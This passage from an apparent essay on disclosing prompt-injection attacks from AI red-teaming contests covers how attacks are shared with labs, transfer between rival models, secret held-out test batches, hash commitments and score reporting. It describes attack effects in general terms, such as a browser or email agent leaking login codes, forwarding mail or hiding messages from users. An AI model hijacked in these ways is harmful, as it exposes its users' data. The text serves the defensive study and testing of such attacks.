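To build their benchmark, the organisers took a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, of which 957 came from open-weight models. If they apply the release policy to that sample, the three AI companies that Dziemian names as collaborators on the competition receive these numbers:

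| Company | Attacks it receives | Attacks it doesn't receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,294 | 1,385 |
| OpenAI | 1,229 | 1,450 |
| Meta | 957 | 1,722 |

Each company therefore gets plenty of material for training, and more than a thousand attacks remain for testing its models. But those models are vulnerable to some of the attacks the company doesn't receive.

### Attacks that work on a rival's model

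Of the 44 attacks in the sample that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% (about 19 to 36 attacks) also worked on each of the other models. Under the policy, the organisers send these attacks to Anthropic, so a rival company that could fix its own closed model may never receive the ones that work on it.

The number for the whole competition is probably somewhat higher, because the benchmark includes at most nine attacks for each model and scenario. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 about 60 times in all. If the attacks left out of the benchmark transfer as well as those in it, the range is about 26 to 49.

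Anthropic would not receive every attack that works on its models either. The benchmark has 454 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4, and between 1% and 5% of those from each model also worked on Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model in the competition. The organisers would send these roughly 5 to 23 attacks to OpenAI or xAI, if xAI receives any data, but not to Anthropic.

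The real gap may be smaller, because a participant could enter the same text against several models, and each company would then get its own copy. The gap also depends on what the organisers count as an attack on a company's model. If an attack written for Claude succeeds on GPT-5 in the rerun, they could reasonably count it as an attack on GPT-5 and send it to OpenAI. If they do that for every rerun, the gap nearly disappears.

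The government institutes could also pass on the missing attacks. But CAISI plans to use its data to advise on future competitions and improve its own measurements, and a company wouldn't learn from either use that a rival's attack works on its model.

These attacks do not necessarily endanger customers. They succeeded in simulated settings with the vendors' filters off, and the participants could see the conversation they were attacking. The organisers could find out which attacks matter by trying them on the rivals' real products, where the terms allow it. Rerunning attacks is cheap. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a paper by the team behind the 2025 contest, puts the computing cost of its transfer experiments at around $1,000, though tests on finished products would take more work.

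If an attack seriously harms users of a rival's product, the organisers should report it to that rival whatever the policy says. They could give the rival a random half of the milder attacks and keep the other half for testing.

At the start of December 2026, Gray Swan's *Latest News* page listed no change to the release policy. That is weak evidence that the policy is still in force, because the page didn't list the company's October competition either.

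### A private leaderboard and a public archive

Gray Swan planned a private leaderboard for its earlier contest, held in spring 2025. The team rechecked the successful attacks with a stricter automatic judge, then picked up to five for each combination of model and scenario, which left 4,700. These attacks made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and made most models break them in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts.

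The team wanted to publish the test cases and keep the leaderboard private, to prevent misuse and stop developers from fitting their models to known attacks. It probably meant to publish the scenarios and withhold the attack strings. Companies would then see their scores but not the strings. This would keep the test usable but leave every company's users exposed to the attacks.

But some companies may have seen the attacks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors, and Gray Swan told participants in its contest announcement, *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, that they were "directly helping the labs secure their models." If the sponsors received attacks that are also in the benchmark, their later models have an advantage on the leaderboard over models from companies that received none. The Arena's policy is better in this respect because outsiders can work out roughly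 what each company has seen.

Microsoft took the opposite approach with a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) publicly released all 208,095 unique submissions. Any developer can train on them, including small companies that competition hosts wouldn't think to contact, and researchers can check one another's results. But attackers can read them too, and they can no longer serve as a held-out test. Releasing every attack is easier to justify when the target is an assistant built for the contest than when it is a product with customers.

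### Reporting the flaw and keeping the wording

In the earlier example of partial sharing, the holder told the vendor that a browser agent loads images from any website, but kept the attack string secret. The holder can then use the string to measure the model and the software separately.

Suppose that before the report, the string makes the agent request the attacker's image in 50 of 100 runs, and all 50 requests leak a login code. The vendor then restricts images. In the next test, the agent still requests the image 50 times, but the software blocks every request. Users are safe from this leak, although the model is as easy to fool as before. A few months later, the vendor releases a new model, and the requests fall to ten. Since nobody reported the string to the vendor, the improvement probably didn't come from training on it.

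The users who remain exposed are those whose agent has another capability that the same wording can exploit. A string that makes the agent request an image might also make it forward an email. Before deciding to keep the wording secret, the holder should try it with each of the agent's tools and report every path that works. If there are too many paths for the vendor to close soon, the wording itself is the main danger, and the holder should report it too.

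### Keeping attacks for a fixed period

A holder can also report everything after a set time. Participants in the 2025 contest had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the event, so someone who broke a model on the first day, 8 March, had to wait 59 days, until 6 May, to disclose the attack.

The rule made no exception for warning a vendor. Participants would have had trouble doing so anyway, because the models were anonymous and anyone who tried to identify them risked disqualification. Only the organisers could match an urgent attack to the right company. When the waiting period ended, participants were free to publish whether or not anyone had fixed the flaw. A better rule would have the organisers report dangerous attacks during the contest and begin the waiting period when the vendor receives the report.

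Testers who want a continuous series of scores can replace their attacks in batches. Suppose they keep three batches of 80 attacks, and about four in each batch work. Every month they write a new batch, report the oldest one to the vendor, and stop using it as a secret test. No attack stays secret for more than about 90 days, and two of the three batches carry over each month.

The overlap matters because a new batch may be harder or easier than the one it replaces. Suppose last month's batch succeeded 5% of the time and this month's succeeds 10% of the time. The agent may have become worse, or the testers may have written stronger attacks. If the older batches still succeed 5% of the time against the same version of the agent, stronger attacks are the more likely explanation. With only 80 attacks in a batch, the testers need several months of results to be confident.

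Replacing the batches doesn't reduce the number of secret attacks, since there are always about 12 working ones that the vendor hasn't been told about. But if a criminal finds one of them, the vendor will hear of it within 90 days. If the tester kept the same 12 all year, the criminal might be able to use it for most of the year.

The time limit should be a maximum. If an attack is too dangerous to keep for 90 days under the earlier rule, the testers should report it at once and accept a smaller batch. They should also set the dates before they see any results. Otherwise they will be tempted to keep an unusually good attack for one more test.

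### Replacing the attacks through new competitions

Testers who retire their attacks need a supply of new ones. Dziemian announced quarterly competitions in March 2026. On that schedule, two more rounds would have taken place by the end of September, but Gray Swan's news page lists no results from later rounds.

Gray Swan did launch a much larger contest, Indirect Prompt Injection Black, on 20 October. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the contest offered $300,000 in prizes, compared with $40,000 for the Arena, and released new scenarios weekly through 2 November. Four such rounds a year would cost $1.2 million in prizes alone. Finding attackers is also a problem. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the best models, because setting up an attack on an agent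 takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

Fredrikson also said that the models on the public site now run with guardrails, whereas the Arena tested models with the vendors' filters off. A lower success rate in the new contest could therefore come from the filters, even if the models haven't improved. The organisers could separate the effect of the filters from any improvement in the models by running a sample of the Arena's old attacks with the guardrails on. An attack that succeeds with guardrails on is also more likely to work on a customer, so there is less excuse for keeping it secret.

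Google DeepMind sponsored the new contest, along with Anthropic, Meta and Reflection AI. If sponsors receive the attacks on their own models, as the Arena's partners did, Google will get attacks that it probably didn't get the first time.

Gray Swan also runs private contests for AI companies, sometimes on models without guardrails. Vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements, which makes leaks less likely. But the agreements could also prevent a participant from warning a second company whose product has the same flaw, so they should specify who will pass on such a warning.

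AI programs may be a cheaper source of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models before wide release. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models scored too well on the commonly used robustness tests for those tests to show further progress. OpenAI uses what GPT-Red finds to improve its own models, so those attacks can't serve as a held-out test of them. An outside tester would need a separate program and would have to keep the attacks it found secret from OpenAI.

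Such a program can also produce many attacks from only a few ideas. Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that a larger set of attacks may be one attack repeated, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Testers who replace 80 old attacks with 80 versions of one new idea haven't really renewed their test. The 2025 contest's prize rules partly addressed this problem, since its main leaderboards gave no extra points for beating the same model twice in the same scenario. However, one person could still use a single template to score in dozens of scenarios.

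### Proving that an attack existed

When testers publish a set of secret attacks, the vendor may suspect that they wrote some of them after seeing the product's new defences. The testers can guard against this with a cryptographic hash of the attacks. Even a small edit to a text changes its hash, so hashes are useless for recognising reworded attacks but very good for proving that a text hasn't changed.

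1. The tester puts the attack string in a file, together with a long random number.
2. The tester computes the file's hash with a standard method such as SHA-256, and publishes only the hash, in a place that records the date and doesn't allow later edits. A public mailing list would do.
3. Months later, the tester publishes the file. Anyone can compute its hash and check that it matches.

The random number is needed because the vendor may already have the attack in its logs from the day of the test. Without it, the vendor could hash every email its assistant had processed and look for a match, which would identify the text the tester was keeping secret.

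If the testers want to reveal some attacks and keep others, they need a separate file and hash for each attack. They should also publish a hash of the list that assigns each attack to the reported half or the reserve. The vendor can then check that nobody moved the harder attacks into the reserve after the fix.

A matching hash proves that the text existed on a certain date, but not that the attack worked then or that the tester kept it secret afterwards. Testers could also easily abuse hashes by publishing them for 100 attacks and revealing only the five that make the vendor look worst, so they should say in advance how many attacks they hashed and eventually reveal them all.

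Vendors could use hashes as well. Anthropic closed the report on the Dispatch attack as a duplicate of something its own staff had found, and outsiders had to take its word for that. If a company published a hash of each internal finding when recording it, it could later prove that it had known about the flaw and for how long.

A hash makes the evidence more trustworthy, but it doesn't protect users, because neither they nor the vendor can learn anything from it. Testers should therefore also set a date for reporting the attack.

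### What to include with a score

Published scores have become more detailed. VentureBeat compared three developers' disclosures and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates for 1 to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards, while OpenAI and Google published neither breakdown. VentureBeat also reports that Anthropic had professional attackers test Claude Opus 4.8 in 129 web environments that it had held out from training. In a coding environment, an automated attacker that adapts to the model succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

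According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on the browser agent with Opus 5 succeeded 0% of the time across 129 test scenarios. If these were the same 129 environments used to test Opus 4.8, it matters a lot whether the attackers wrote new attacks for Opus 5 or reran the old ones, because Anthropic could have kept the environments out of training and still learned from the attacks that beat Opus 4.8 in them.

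The Decoder also reports that in a test by Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. If that test uses the Arena's attacks, Anthropic may have received almost half of them. A separate rate for the attacks Anthropic didn't receive would be much more informative.

The testers who divided their 400 attacks on the email assistant could publish a report like this one. The dates and the number of ideas are invented.

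| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Version 8, released 25 February, tested 3 March with default settings and filters on |
| Attempts | One per attack |
| Half used for reports | 0 of 200 succeeded; the vendor received the ten that had worked on 1 February |
| Reserve | 5 of 200 succeeded (2.5%; 95% interval 0.8% to 5.7%) |
| Other ways the vendor may have seen the reserve | Its servers processed all 200 attacks on 20 January and 3 March |
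| Distinct ideas in the reserve | About 30, from 12 people |
| Earlier scores from this reserve | None given to the vendor since the fix |
| Working attacks not yet reported | Five; the worst hides messages from the user |
| Date for reporting them | 1 April at the latest |

The testers shouldn't combine the results from the two halves, because five successes in 400 attacks would give a rate of 1.25%, half the rate for attacks the vendor hadn't been told about.

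The date of the report matters because the vendor needs time to use it. If the testers had reported the ten attacks on 24 February, the day before the release, the vendor probably couldn't have trained version 8 on them. The zero in the reported half would then be better evidence about the model, though the vendor could still have added a quick filter.

Customers deciding whether to let the assistant send mail without approval learn more from the number of unreported attacks than criminals do, especially when the testers also describe the worst harm. Some vendors will object to publishing the number because it reveals that working attacks exist, but criminals can already assume that about almost any agent. A bounty's terms may forbid revealing even that a flaw exists, so testers should get permission to publish the number before they begin testing.

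If the testers find on 3 March that one of the five attacks can also forward login codes, they should report it that day instead of waiting until 1 April, and change the entry for unreported attacks from five to four.
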